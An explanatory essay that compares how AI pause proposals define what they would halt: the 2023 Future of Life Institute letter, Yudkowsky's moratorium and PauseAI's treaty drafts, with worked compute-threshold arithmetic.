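# What an "AI pause" would halt: how advocacy proposals define it

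## What must a proposal specify before "pause" means something definite?

An AI pause, or moratorium, is a halt to some stated part of AI development that its supporters intend to be temporary, ending on a set date or when some condition is met. A ban, or prohibition, either has no planned end or can be ended only by a new law or treaty. Calls for both have multiplied since March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked laboratories in an open letter to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Letters, draft treaties, bills and campaign platforms now use the same few words for quite different rules.

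David Manheim argued in *What's in a Pause?* (2023) that nobody can usefully agree or disagree with a moratorium until its author has said what it includes, when it would start and how it would work. Which details matter depends on how companies build AI models, because a halt could apply to almost any stage of that process.

### From chips to a model in use

Building a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability of its time, takes specialised hardware. Nvidia's H100, one of the most common AI chips in mid-2025, costs about $30,000, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*. It needs enough power and cooling that it has to run in a data centre, and chips of this kind outperform ordinary processors on AI work by a factor of tens to thousands. A government could stop production of these chips or construction of the data centres that house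 them. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) outline a moratorium on chip production, which they suggest might delay dangerous AI by decades if it began soon enough, even if governments left existing chips alone.

Next the developer collects and cleans data and starts pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A model is a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Many people who say "pause" have this stage in mind. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim's post, wrote that his friends most often mean a limit on language models' training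 compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. Such a limit would also restrict some safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to research in which developers build safeguards into a model by choosing its pretraining data, and testing this at frontier scale requires a frontier-scale run.

After pretraining, developers shape the model's skills and behaviour through post-training. They train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training has usually needed less compute than pretraining and much more human labour. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when models are used. So if a drafter writes "pretraining" but means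 "training", the proposal would still let companies improve the models they already have.

Engineers then connect the model to tools, filters and an interface, and the company deploys it, which means putting it to use among its own staff, for selected customers or for the public. The company may also release the model itself, either as weights that anyone can download or through a paid connection to its servers. A halt on public release alone would still let the company use the model internally. That matters because, according to *AI breakout time* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, unreleased models still help researchers develop their successors faster. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing and safety policies, uses a rule against deploying language models but not against training them as its example of totally mis-aimed regulation. Manheim similarly worried that a voluntary six-month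 pause could be a smokescreen for carrying on as before and delaying releases slightly.

Inference means running a trained model to produce answers or actions. Stopping it would shut off AI tools that people use every day, so it is a much more drastic halt than the others. Barnett and colleagues still treat restricting inference as a separate power that governments may need, because a limit on training comes too late if someone has already trained a dangerous system.

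Research contributes to all of these stages. Some of it is capability research, which aims to make AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. This mainly produces algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same capability with less compute. A government could ban particular lines of capability research, but it would need a way to find out who was doing it.

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) covers several of these points. The pause begins when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Its developer then stops training and fine-tuning it, stops developing and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett are less certain whether developers should also stop doing that research.

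Supporters of a pause can disagree over the choice of point alone. Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governorship in November 2026 after a campaign focused on an immediate moratorium on data-centre construction. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, David Krueger (2026), an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wants a pause on AI development and thinks such a moratorium is not enough. He wants the industry to stop making chips that can train models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which could only run approved models. If a company trains its next model in a data centre it finished last year, a construction moratorium would not affect it, but Krueger's plan aims to replace the chips it is using. The moratorium would forbid the company from building a new data centre and filling it with inference-only chips, which Krueger's chip rule would allow.

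### Five blanks

An author who wants "pause" to mean something definite has five blanks to fill:

- the object of the halt, which is the activity that must stop;
- the limit above which it must stop, and the way of measuring that limit;
- who must obey;
- what is exempt;
- the lifting condition, which is what must happen before the activity may resume.

The stages above are the candidates for the first blank. The others are easier to overlook.

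A proposal must specify who has to obey it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here for himself, distinguishes individual from collective restraint. One developer can slow down alone, for instance by using its lead over its rivals to do safety work, or several can slow down together, through an agreement or under a regulator. The two allow different amounts of time, since a company that uses its lead this way has only as long as the lead lasts. Manheim rules out individual restraint altogether, because he thinks a halt by a single company or country is not credible without assurances and gives an advantage to the least responsible developers.

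Exemptions tend to go unstated because everyone assumes them. Manheim wrote his down. Existing systems would stay in use, academics could keep studying current models, safety research could continue if it did not involve building dangerous systems, and developers could proceed with systems they had reasonably shown to be low-risk. He admitted that it was unclear how they would show this. Writing the exemptions down helped because readers could then object. One reader pointed out that some of the present-day harms Manheim cited came from special-purpose models, such as one for designing molecules, which a halt on frontier language models would probably not affect. Manheim answered that governments need to track compute in both cases. That may be so, but tracking compute is a different measure from a halt, and the exchange showed that the halt he wanted might not address some of the harms he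 listed.

The condition for lifting a pause can be a date. Any other condition requires someone to judge whether it has been met. Carlsmith calls halting further progress "red-lighting" and approving a next step once it is safe enough "green-lighting". He expects green-lighting to be harder to organise, because an international body that approves new models may need to see companies' secrets. He also doubts that a single pause is the right way to think about restraint. He would prefer restraints that apply afresh at each new level of capability, with achievable standards that developers must meet before going further.

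The conditions for lifting a pause need not concern safety, either. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he wants development to resume, as slowly as possible without losing to China. The pause would then end because diplomacy had failed, regardless of any progress on making AI safe. Lifland was responding to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable and argues instead for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the rate at which AI capabilities advance without necessarily stopping training.

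A proposal's label does not reliably show when, or whether, the halt would end. Krueger asks for an "indefinite" moratorium, which is a ban if no condition for lifting it is stated. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, which Krueger cites, would temporarily pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive work, though every proposal words the definition differently.

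### Measuring the limit

People who agree to halt frontier training can still want incompatible limits. *AI breakout time* lists several options. Regulators could freeze each company at its present level, or let the others catch up with the leader and go no further. They could name a dangerous capability and forbid progress beyond it. They could also cap the number of chips one owner may hold, or the compute used in one training run. The post favours a limit based on time, under which permitted systems must be weak enough that a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to get from them to a dangerous one.

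The cap on a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that chips perform on decimal numbers. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or data centre. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, in FLOP, above which a rule applies. *Is a pause enforceable?* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for halting AI or verifying a treaty on it, and uses a separate table for the FLOP thresholds.

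Nobody has to count the operations one by one. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived an estimate that researchers still use. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N operations. Engineers call this the forward pass. In training there is also a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, and it costs about twice as much, or 4N. That makes 6N operations for each training token. For a run over D tokens:

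training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine sustaining 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need almost 19 years to do that much computation, and a thousand such machines would need about a week. A pause would have allowed this training run if the threshold were 10²⁴ FLOP but prohibited it if the threshold were 10²³.

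The limit applies to the product of N and D, so a model with half the parameters and twice the training tokens counts the same. A proposal must also define N and D. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan's group left out the parameters that turn tokens and their positions into numbers, while the Chinchilla study counted all parameters. The formula gives the compute for only one run, so a proposal must also specify which runs count, because developers have ways around a threshold that depend on that choice.

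### Alexander's four kinds of pause

Manheim's post was part of a debate in September 2023 among people who nearly all thought AI dangerous. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported in *Pause For Thought* (October 2023) that they nonetheless could not agree on what they meant by "pause". He sorted them into four groups that each wanted a different kind of halt and a fifth that wanted none.

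Alexander's "simple pause" asks AI companies to stop for six months, or perhaps somewhat longer. A "surgical pause" starts just before someone builds dangerous AI and lasts as long as the lead over less careful rivals allows, which would be just under two years if China were two years behind. A supporter of a surgical pause should therefore probably oppose a six-month pause starting today. A "regulatory pause" lasts until governments have set up an agency to vet frontier models, like the one that approves medicines in the United States. A "total stop" is for those who expect AI systems to fool regulators or to be dangerous even during testing. Alexander found it hard to imagine a total stop that worked for more than a few years, though he allowed that it might gain a few decades.

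These categories differ mainly in when the halt starts and what ends it. They also partly specify who must obey, since a leading laboratory could carry out a surgical pause alone, while a total stop needs every country. But they all halt nearly the same thing. Alexander assumed that in a successful pause governments would ban frontier models, "for example" those with more training compute than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Smaller models and new uses of existing ones would be free to proceed or would go to a regulator. This roughly specifies what is exempt, and gives an example of the limit but no number. His categories do not distinguish a halt on training from a halt on post-training, use inside a company, or research.

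The omission affects his "compute overhang" objection to the simple pause. He argues that chips would keep improving during the halt, so when it ended companies would use six months of better hardware all at once and AI would advance in a jump. This objection holds for a pause on training, but it is much weaker for a pause on chip production, as in the moratorium that Barnett and colleagues describe, because far less new hardware would accumulate.

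Holly Elmore, who was leading protests against AI companies, objected to this sorting. She told Alexander by email that he had taken the distinction between a mere pause and a regulatory pause from the opponents. She said most people asking for a pause want a long one, which would give researchers time to learn how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, or governments time to put effective rules in place. If the technical problem has no solution, the pause would, in her view, at least keep people alive. In that case the halt would never end, so what Elmore calls a pause could turn out to be a ban, and nobody would know which at the start.

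## What did the 2023 open letter ask laboratories to stop?

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to pause immediately, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". The letter is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI announced GPT-4. The institute's staff drafted it in consultation with AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Other signatories saw the text only when the institute asked them to sign. By 5 May, the institute had counted 27,565 signatures.

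On 31 March the institute answered its critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The FAQ changed the request in several places, so the institute's staff were right to add that the answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

### The clauses

The letter asked laboratories to stop training. It complained of a race to "develop and deploy" ever more powerful models, but its request did not cover deployment, research or hardware. Some readers thought the request was broader. WIRED's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* opened by describing a pause on "development and testing". Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported that the computer scientist Andrew Ng had called a moratorium on "making A.I. progress beyond GPT-4" a terrible idea. Ng pointed to new applications in education,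 healthcare and food, but developers could have kept building those with GPT-4 during the pause.

The letter asks for a pause of "at least 6 months" and sets no maximum. The institute's FAQ drops "at least" and refers only to six months. During that time, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, so that any system that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The drafters did not say whether a company could resume training after six months if the protocols were unfinished. Earlier in the letter, they wrote that powerful systems should be developed only once "we" are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. If the pause depends on that condition, it might last for decades, and it is unclear who "we" are. The standard of proof is also uncertain. A footnote to "safe beyond a reasonable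 doubt" cites a much easier standard from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which is that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk".

The institute's precedents for a pause differ in whether the work was meant to resume. In the letter, it listed human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics as cases where society had "hit pause", but many countries ban human cloning with no plan to allow it later. In the FAQ, the institute chose a better example, the Asilomar conference of 1975. Biologists had halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and at the conference they agreed on rules under which the research could go ahead.

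The letter called on "all AI labs" to pause and said the pause should "include all key actors". The institute later explained that only a very small pool of developers could train such models, but it did not list them. A careful company could therefore justify continuing by saying that it would stop as soon as every key actor did.

The pause also had to be public and verifiable. A company can make its pause public with a press release, but, as both Kahn and WIRED noted, the drafters did not explain how anyone would verify it.

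If laboratories could not enact the pause quickly, the letter asked governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". It did not specify how quickly, or which governments. WIRED wrote that governments were unlikely to do this within six months. If they did not, the moratorium would begin after the period it was meant to cover. Presumably it would then have run for its own six months, but this is a guess.

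The letter called for a step back from the race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", not "a pause on AI development in general". It asked researchers to focus instead on making existing systems more accurate, safe, interpretable and trustworthy, among other qualities. In the FAQ, the institute added that people could keep using systems already on the market.

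### "More powerful" and "larger"

The letter sets the limit at systems "more powerful than GPT-4", while the FAQ uses "larger than GPT-4". Responding to the objection that nobody knew what "more powerful" meant, the institute wrote that most researchers regarded the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for power, so a pause could "for example" apply to runs above some threshold. The institute did not give a number for that threshold, but PauseAI, a campaign group, later did.

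These are three different tests. Power is what a model can do, size is normally its number of parameters, and training compute also depends on the amount of data. Take a rival model of the same design as GPT-4 with half the parameters and four times the training tokens. If GPT-4's training compute is about 6 × N × D, the rival's is:

6 × (N/2) × 4D = 12 × N × D

A rival model could be half the size of GPT-4 but take twice the compute to train. A rule against models larger than GPT-4 would permit it, while a compute threshold set at GPT-4's level would forbid it. Whether it was more powerful than GPT-4 would depend on how good its data and training methods were.

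The AI company DeepMind had already trained a model, Chinchilla, that did better on most tests than the company's earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla used about the same amount of training compute but had a quarter as many parameters.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected his company to move in this direction. Three weeks after the letter, he said that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that "we'll make them better in other ways," as BigDATAwire reported in *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023). A company that improved its models without making them larger could follow the FAQ's rule and still break the letter's.

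Max Tegmark, the institute's president, seems to have wanted both rules. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, Albergotti (2023) asked him that September whether all automation research should stop, and he replied that the letter had called for a pause only on "ever more gigantic models". He also called the trend towards smaller, more efficient models "even more scary" and compared it to nuclear weapons that fit in a suitcase. A limit on size would not cover these models, though Tegmark said they were not much less powerful.

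Outsiders could not have applied any of the three tests. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. If Google had wanted to comply, it could not have known whether its next model would be larger than GPT-4 or use more compute. Gary Marcus raised the problem in *A temporary pause on training*, on the day he announced that he had signed the letter. He asked what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and how anyone would know, given that OpenAI had published no details of its architecture or training data.

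Power was easier to observe in one respect, because anyone could test GPT-4. But its results were uneven. WIRED described a model that scored highly on academic exams and still made trivial errors of logic. A new model might write better code than GPT-4 and give worse legal advice, and the letter did not specify which abilities counted. Outsiders also could not test a rival model that was still in training, and even its developer could compare it with GPT-4 only after much of the training that the letter was meant to prevent. A developer chooses a model's size and can plan its compute before training starts, so limits on these can work in advance, provided that somebody publishes the number.

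### Four cases

The table applies each test to four things a company might have wanted to do in the spring of 2023.

| What the company does | "More powerful than GPT-4" | "Larger than GPT-4" | More training compute than GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a smaller model that turns out better than GPT-4 | Forbids it | Allows it | Depends on how much data the company uses |
| Trains GPT-4 further | Forbids it if the model gains ability | Allows it | Depends on whether earlier training counts |
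| Continues a run already under way on a bigger model | Unclear until someone tests the model | Forbids it | Forbids it, at the latest when the run passes GPT-4's total |
| Releases a model it has finished training | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |

Further training of GPT-4 is the most awkward case, because the letter appears both to forbid and to recommend it. A more accurate GPT-4 would, in the ordinary sense, be more powerful than the GPT-4 of March 2023. But the letter also called for making existing systems more accurate, and Kahn understood it to allow their refinement. The sensible interpretation is that the ban was meant for new models. OpenAI could then have kept improving GPT-4 for six months, while competitors without an equally powerful model could not have trained one that surpassed it. Altman himself complained about this gap. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere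 close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, he said that OpenAI was doing "other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues the letter had "totally left out".

An early draft was more explicit about training runs already under way. It asked for a halt to training beyond GPT-4 "including the currently-being-trained GPT-5". OpenAI told WIRED that it was not training GPT-5, and the final version omits the phrase. The word "immediately" still suggests that a company had to stop mid-run. But a half-trained model may well be weaker than GPT-4, and a company could have argued that it would stop when the model reached GPT-4's level.

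The last row of the table matters because a model can be released long after it is trained. OpenAI told WIRED that it had worked on GPT-4's safety for more than six months after training it. A company with a finished but unreleased model in March 2023 could therefore have prepared and released it during the pause without breaking any clause of the letter. People who wanted to stop releases had to ask for that separately. In the same week, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which is run by Marc Rotenberg, a signatory of the letter, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to block new releases of GPT models.

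### What the signatories wanted

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked some early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with their university. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. They conceded that the sample was very small and biased. It shows the range of views among early expert signatories, but not how common each view was among the tens of thousands who signed later.

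Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, and an anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Some signed hoping to give companies an excuse to be careful, others to prompt regulators to act or to get the public's attention.

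Their own proposals differed in what they would halt, as well as in strictness:

- James Koppel, a software researcher, thought nobody could safely develop a system more powerful than GPT-4, and would not accept even a 1% chance of extinction.
- Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, wanted to limit public access to very large models, and suggested a size limit for models trained on certain subjects.
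- Phillip Isola, who studies machine learning at MIT, would have been more comfortable if AI development took place only in research settings.
- Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, wanted strong regulation of industry that did not hold back research.
- Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing.

Koppel's position amounts to a ban on systems above a certain level of ability, and Rosman's is mostly a limit on deployment. Perilli did not want any halt. The thousands of signatures under one sentence are therefore weak evidence of how many people wanted what it asked for.

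Marcus gave the narrowest reading of the letter in *The Open Letter Controversy*, where he defended it as a request to pause "one very specific project" briefly while leaving the vast majority of AI research alone. He may have meant GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet begun to train.

The campaign's leaders also had modest expectations. Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause, and that his main aim was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute, said in the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that he had supported the letter to make experts' fears known and see how people responded. A vague limit does less damage in a letter meant to start a conversation, but readers had no way of knowing that this was its purpose.

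### What the laboratories did

No major laboratory announced a pause. Anthropic told Kahn that it was helpful for people to debate ways of making AI safer, and referred him to an old blog post. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. In May he told the US Senate that the company was "not currently training what will be GPT-5". That statement covered only a model by that name, and a commenter on the forum post *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* wondered whether OpenAI was training a "GPT-4.5" instead. If OpenAI was training no other model beyond GPT-4 either, it was already doing what the letter asked without having agreed to it, but nobody outside the company could tell whether that was the case.

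Altman objected that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". On 30 May he signed a 22-word statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) observed that this statement was hardly more nuanced. It also did not ask anyone to stop anything, which may help explain why many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter signed this one.

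When the six-month pause requested in the letter would have ended, on 22 September, the industry was moving faster. Amazon announced that month that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) compared the supposed pause to a starting gun. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed that spring, thought the letter was making companies more careful but admitted that it was impossible to know.

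The institute's request had changed by then. Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, now spoke of "slowing down" AI development, which Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) called a subtle reframing. The institute's policy recommendations included registration of large collections of computing hardware and licences for deployment, a stage the letter had left out. Tegmark still wanted a pause, but with a safety condition instead of an end date. He told The Guardian, as The Decoder reported, that making models "more powerful than what we have now" had to stop until they could meet agreed safety standards. The limit would now be the best model at the time he was speaking.

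### Yudkowsky's alternative

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has argued for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, refused to sign the letter. He wrote in TIME on 29 March 2023 that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but that the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs. The field had taken more than 60 years to reach that point, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half that long. His "moratorium" was a ban, since he named no condition for lifting it.

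Yudkowsky's proposal also covers more activities than the letter. Governments would shut down all large training runs and all large clusters of GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI, and would track every GPU sold. Companies also use large clusters to answer users' questions, so his proposal could close some existing products, which the letter left alone, depending on what he meant by "large". He described the clusters as the places where developers refine the most powerful AIs, which suggests that he was thinking of training.

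Yudkowsky was stricter about who must obey, allowing no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries that joined would have to be willing to destroy a data centre in a country that had not. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. He replied two days later that he meant conventional attacks, even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation. He accepted that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor as a precedent for going further. The only exemption he considered was for AI trained solely on biology problems, without text from the internet, and he would have dropped it if it began to complicate matters.

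He proposed a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Regulators could apply this limit without knowing OpenAI's secrets, because it doesn't depend on a comparison with GPT-4. The ceiling would fall over the years as training methods improve. For example, if developers came to need ten times less compute to reach the same ability, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²³ to keep ability at the same level.

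Yudkowsky gave neither a starting figure nor a schedule. To set the schedule, regulators would have to measure how much ability developers can get from a given amount of compute. They would still have to decide what counts as "more powerful", but they could do so once for the whole industry instead of for each model. If they underestimated how much this ability had improved, companies could train more capable models every year without exceeding the ceiling.

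## What would PauseAI's global proposal forbid?

PauseAI, a campaign group that Joep Meindertsma started on a chat server in 2023, adopted the open letter's phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" and attached numbers to it. The group now has an organised presence in more than 15 countries, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by da Rui and Fournes. Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive.

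In a plan dated 9 October, PauseAI (2024) proposed that all members of the United Nations sign a treaty and set up an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The new agency would approve deployments and new training runs above a certain size, and hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research. Developers could train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only "if their safety can be guaranteed". To catch developers who broke this rule, governments would track chips, monitor energy use, inspect data centres and reward whistleblowers.

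The main object of the halt is therefore training, as in the letter, although PauseAI also wants limits on publishing algorithms and on improving hardware. It offers three tests, and a system that meets any one of them counts as more powerful than GPT-4:

- it has more than 10¹² parameters, which is a trillion;
- its developer uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it;
- its capabilities "are expected to exceed GPT-4".

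### What each test catches

PauseAI presumably chose the two numbers to approximate GPT-4, but OpenAI withheld the real figures. If OpenAI used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, an exact copy of the model would count as more powerful than GPT-4 under the rule.

For an ordinary model, the compute threshold is stricter than the parameter limit. Training a model with N parameters at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP. This reaches the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP when N is about 290 billion, less than a third of the trillion-parameter limit.

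The parameter test matters for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. Suppose a model has 1.2 trillion parameters but uses 40 billion of them per token, and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is well under the compute threshold, but the model exceeds the parameter limit.

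Now take an ordinary model with 70 billion parameters, the same size as Chinchilla, and train it on 15 trillion tokens, almost 11 times as many as Chinchilla had:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This model has 7% of the permitted parameters and uses 63% of the permitted compute, so only the capability test could stop its training run. Its developer could train it on almost 24 trillion tokens in total before crossing the compute threshold.

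PauseAI added the capability test for such cases. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* explains that better data, better algorithms and better ways of running models can make small models dangerous too. As these methods improve, the two numbers cover a smaller share of the models that worry PauseAI, and the treaty depends more on the capability test, which is the hardest to apply.

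### Who decides what is "expected"?

PauseAI admits that a cap on capabilities is tricky to enforce, because it is hard to predict a model's capabilities before training. It does not name anyone to make those predictions.

The developer knows the most about a planned run, since it has chosen the data and probably trained smaller versions first. But it also wants permission for the run, so it has a reason to forecast low. The agency is the more natural choice to make the forecast because it would already receive applications for all but the smallest runs. It would still depend on the developer for much of its information.

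The agency would also need a rule for doubtful cases. Suppose its staff think a planned model has a 40% chance of surpassing GPT-4. In ordinary English, they do not expect it to, so the run could proceed. If their forecasts are accurate, four in ten such runs will produce a model that the treaty was supposed to prevent. Refusing permission whenever the chance was above 5% would prevent most of these models, but it would also stop many runs whose models would not have surpassed GPT-4, and it would stretch the meaning of "expected".

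Some forecasts will be wrong. If the 70-billion-parameter model turns out better than GPT-4, the developer has broken no rule, because nobody expected that result. PauseAI wants oversight during training, so perhaps an inspector could stop the run once the model began to outperform GPT-4 on tests, but the proposal does not explicitly give inspectors that power. It also does not require the developer to delete the finished model, though the agency could still refuse to let anyone deploy it.

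### What changed in 2025 and 2026

PauseAI (2025) issued a new version of its proposal on 4 February 2025 that no longer mentions GPT-4. It keeps the limits of a trillion parameters and 10²⁵ FLOP but changes other parts.

| | October 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training that the pause covers | Systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | "The most powerful general AI systems" |
| Term that the three tests define | "More powerful than GPT-4" | "General" |
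| Capability test | Expected to exceed GPT-4 | Expected to score more than 86% on MMLU |
| Countries | All UN members sign | All countries support the process, and no single country can veto it |

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to physics. PauseAI replaced its reference to GPT-4 with an MMLU score close to the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for that model. The new test is easier to check because inspectors who disagree about whether a finished model is "more capable than GPT-4" can give it the questions and count the right answers. However, someone still has to predict the score before training starts.

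However, MMLU is a poor measure of the abilities that worry PauseAI, which says it wants to restrict models that can manipulate people, plan strategically and write code. MMLU includes questions about computer science, but a model does not have to write a working program to answer them. A developer could train an excellent programming model on little law or history and keep its MMLU score below 86%.

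Any UN member could block a treaty that needs every member's signature, and the change to the list of countries fixed this weakness. In the 2025 version, PauseAI calls the involvement of the United States and China crucial and asks for a fast process that no single country can veto. It also says the process needs support from all countries, so it is still unclear whether the treaty could start without some of them. PauseAI has separately written that governments should punish countries that do not comply, usually with economic sanctions and in extreme cases perhaps with military force. It leaves open whether a country that never signed the treaty can count as not complying, while Yudkowsky has said it can.

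PauseAI's position on countries acting alone has also shifted. Both versions of the proposal urged individual countries to implement the pause immediately, and singled out the United States and California. In 2026, da Rui and Fournes wrote that their demand is for a binding international treaty and "never a unilateral pause". A Californian law against training larger models would have been a success by the earlier standard, but PauseAI no longer asks for such a law, which might even feed the worry that the West will pause while China wins. The demand for a treaty has not changed. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) reported that the French group Pause IA had called a march for 14 November from the American embassy to the Chinese one to demand a treaty.

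In 2026, PauseAI's website still summarised the proposal as a temporary pause on training "the most powerful general AI systems". An April revision by PauseAI (2026) names the new body the AI Safety Agency and would give countries a veto over some deployments.

### Small models and narrow ones

A developer would need the agency's approval to train a model long before reaching any of the three tests. PauseAI's 2024 and 2025 versions both suggest 1 billion parameters as an example of the threshold for approval.

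That is a thousand times lower than the limit on parameters. Training a model of this size on 20 tokens per parameter takes 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰), or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 80,000 times less than the compute threshold. A machine with a few chips like the H100 can sustain 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and would finish in about 33 hours. The agency would have to deal with university groups and small start-ups as well as the handful of companies that the open letter was aimed at.

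PauseAI does not say what an applicant must show to get permission. The agency might approve every run it did not expect to surpass GPT-4, which would make the threshold mainly a reporting requirement. It might also refuse permission for other reasons, and the treaty would then restrict far more than frontier training. The low threshold is clearly useful for alerting the agency to models, since it can't forecast the capabilities of models it doesn't know about. The agency would learn of the 70-billion-parameter model above only because of this rule.

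PauseAI expects that researchers will need to study bigger systems to learn how to make them safe, and wants the agency to be able to approve certain otherwise banned training runs if it can be sure they are safe. The treaty's main clause is therefore closer to a licensing requirement with a very demanding standard than to a complete ban.

The proposal exempts narrow AI, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, from its ban on powerful systems, but its approval threshold applies to "AI models" in general. A hospital training a cancer-detection model with 2 billion parameters would not fall under the ban but would apparently still have to apply to the agency for approval.

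PauseAI left "narrow" undefined because companies would have strong incentives to stretch any definition. It relies on the three tests instead, which work well for small specialised models but less well for large ones. For example, the 2024 version would ban a model that only designs drugs, trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only if it is a "general" system, so somebody would have to draw the line between general and narrow that PauseAI avoided drawing. Under the 2025 version, any model over the compute threshold is "general" by definition, including the drug model. Yet PauseAI adds straight afterwards that the rule does not target narrow AI, so the text supports both banning the model and allowing it.

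Among other measures to slow AI down, PauseAI wants to ban training on copyrighted material. This ban might forbid more training than the three tests do, since it has no minimum size and no exemption for narrow systems. In most countries, copyright covers new writing and pictures automatically, so few developers who collect data from the web could comply. Read literally, the ban even covers material that a developer has paid to use. PauseAI probably did not mean this, since one of its reasons for the ban is to help with copyright problems, which a licence already solves.

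### When the pause would end

The pause would have no fixed length, and PauseAI stresses that it differs from the six-month pause in the open letter. The group has described the condition for lifting the pause in several ways, and these versions could be met many years apart.

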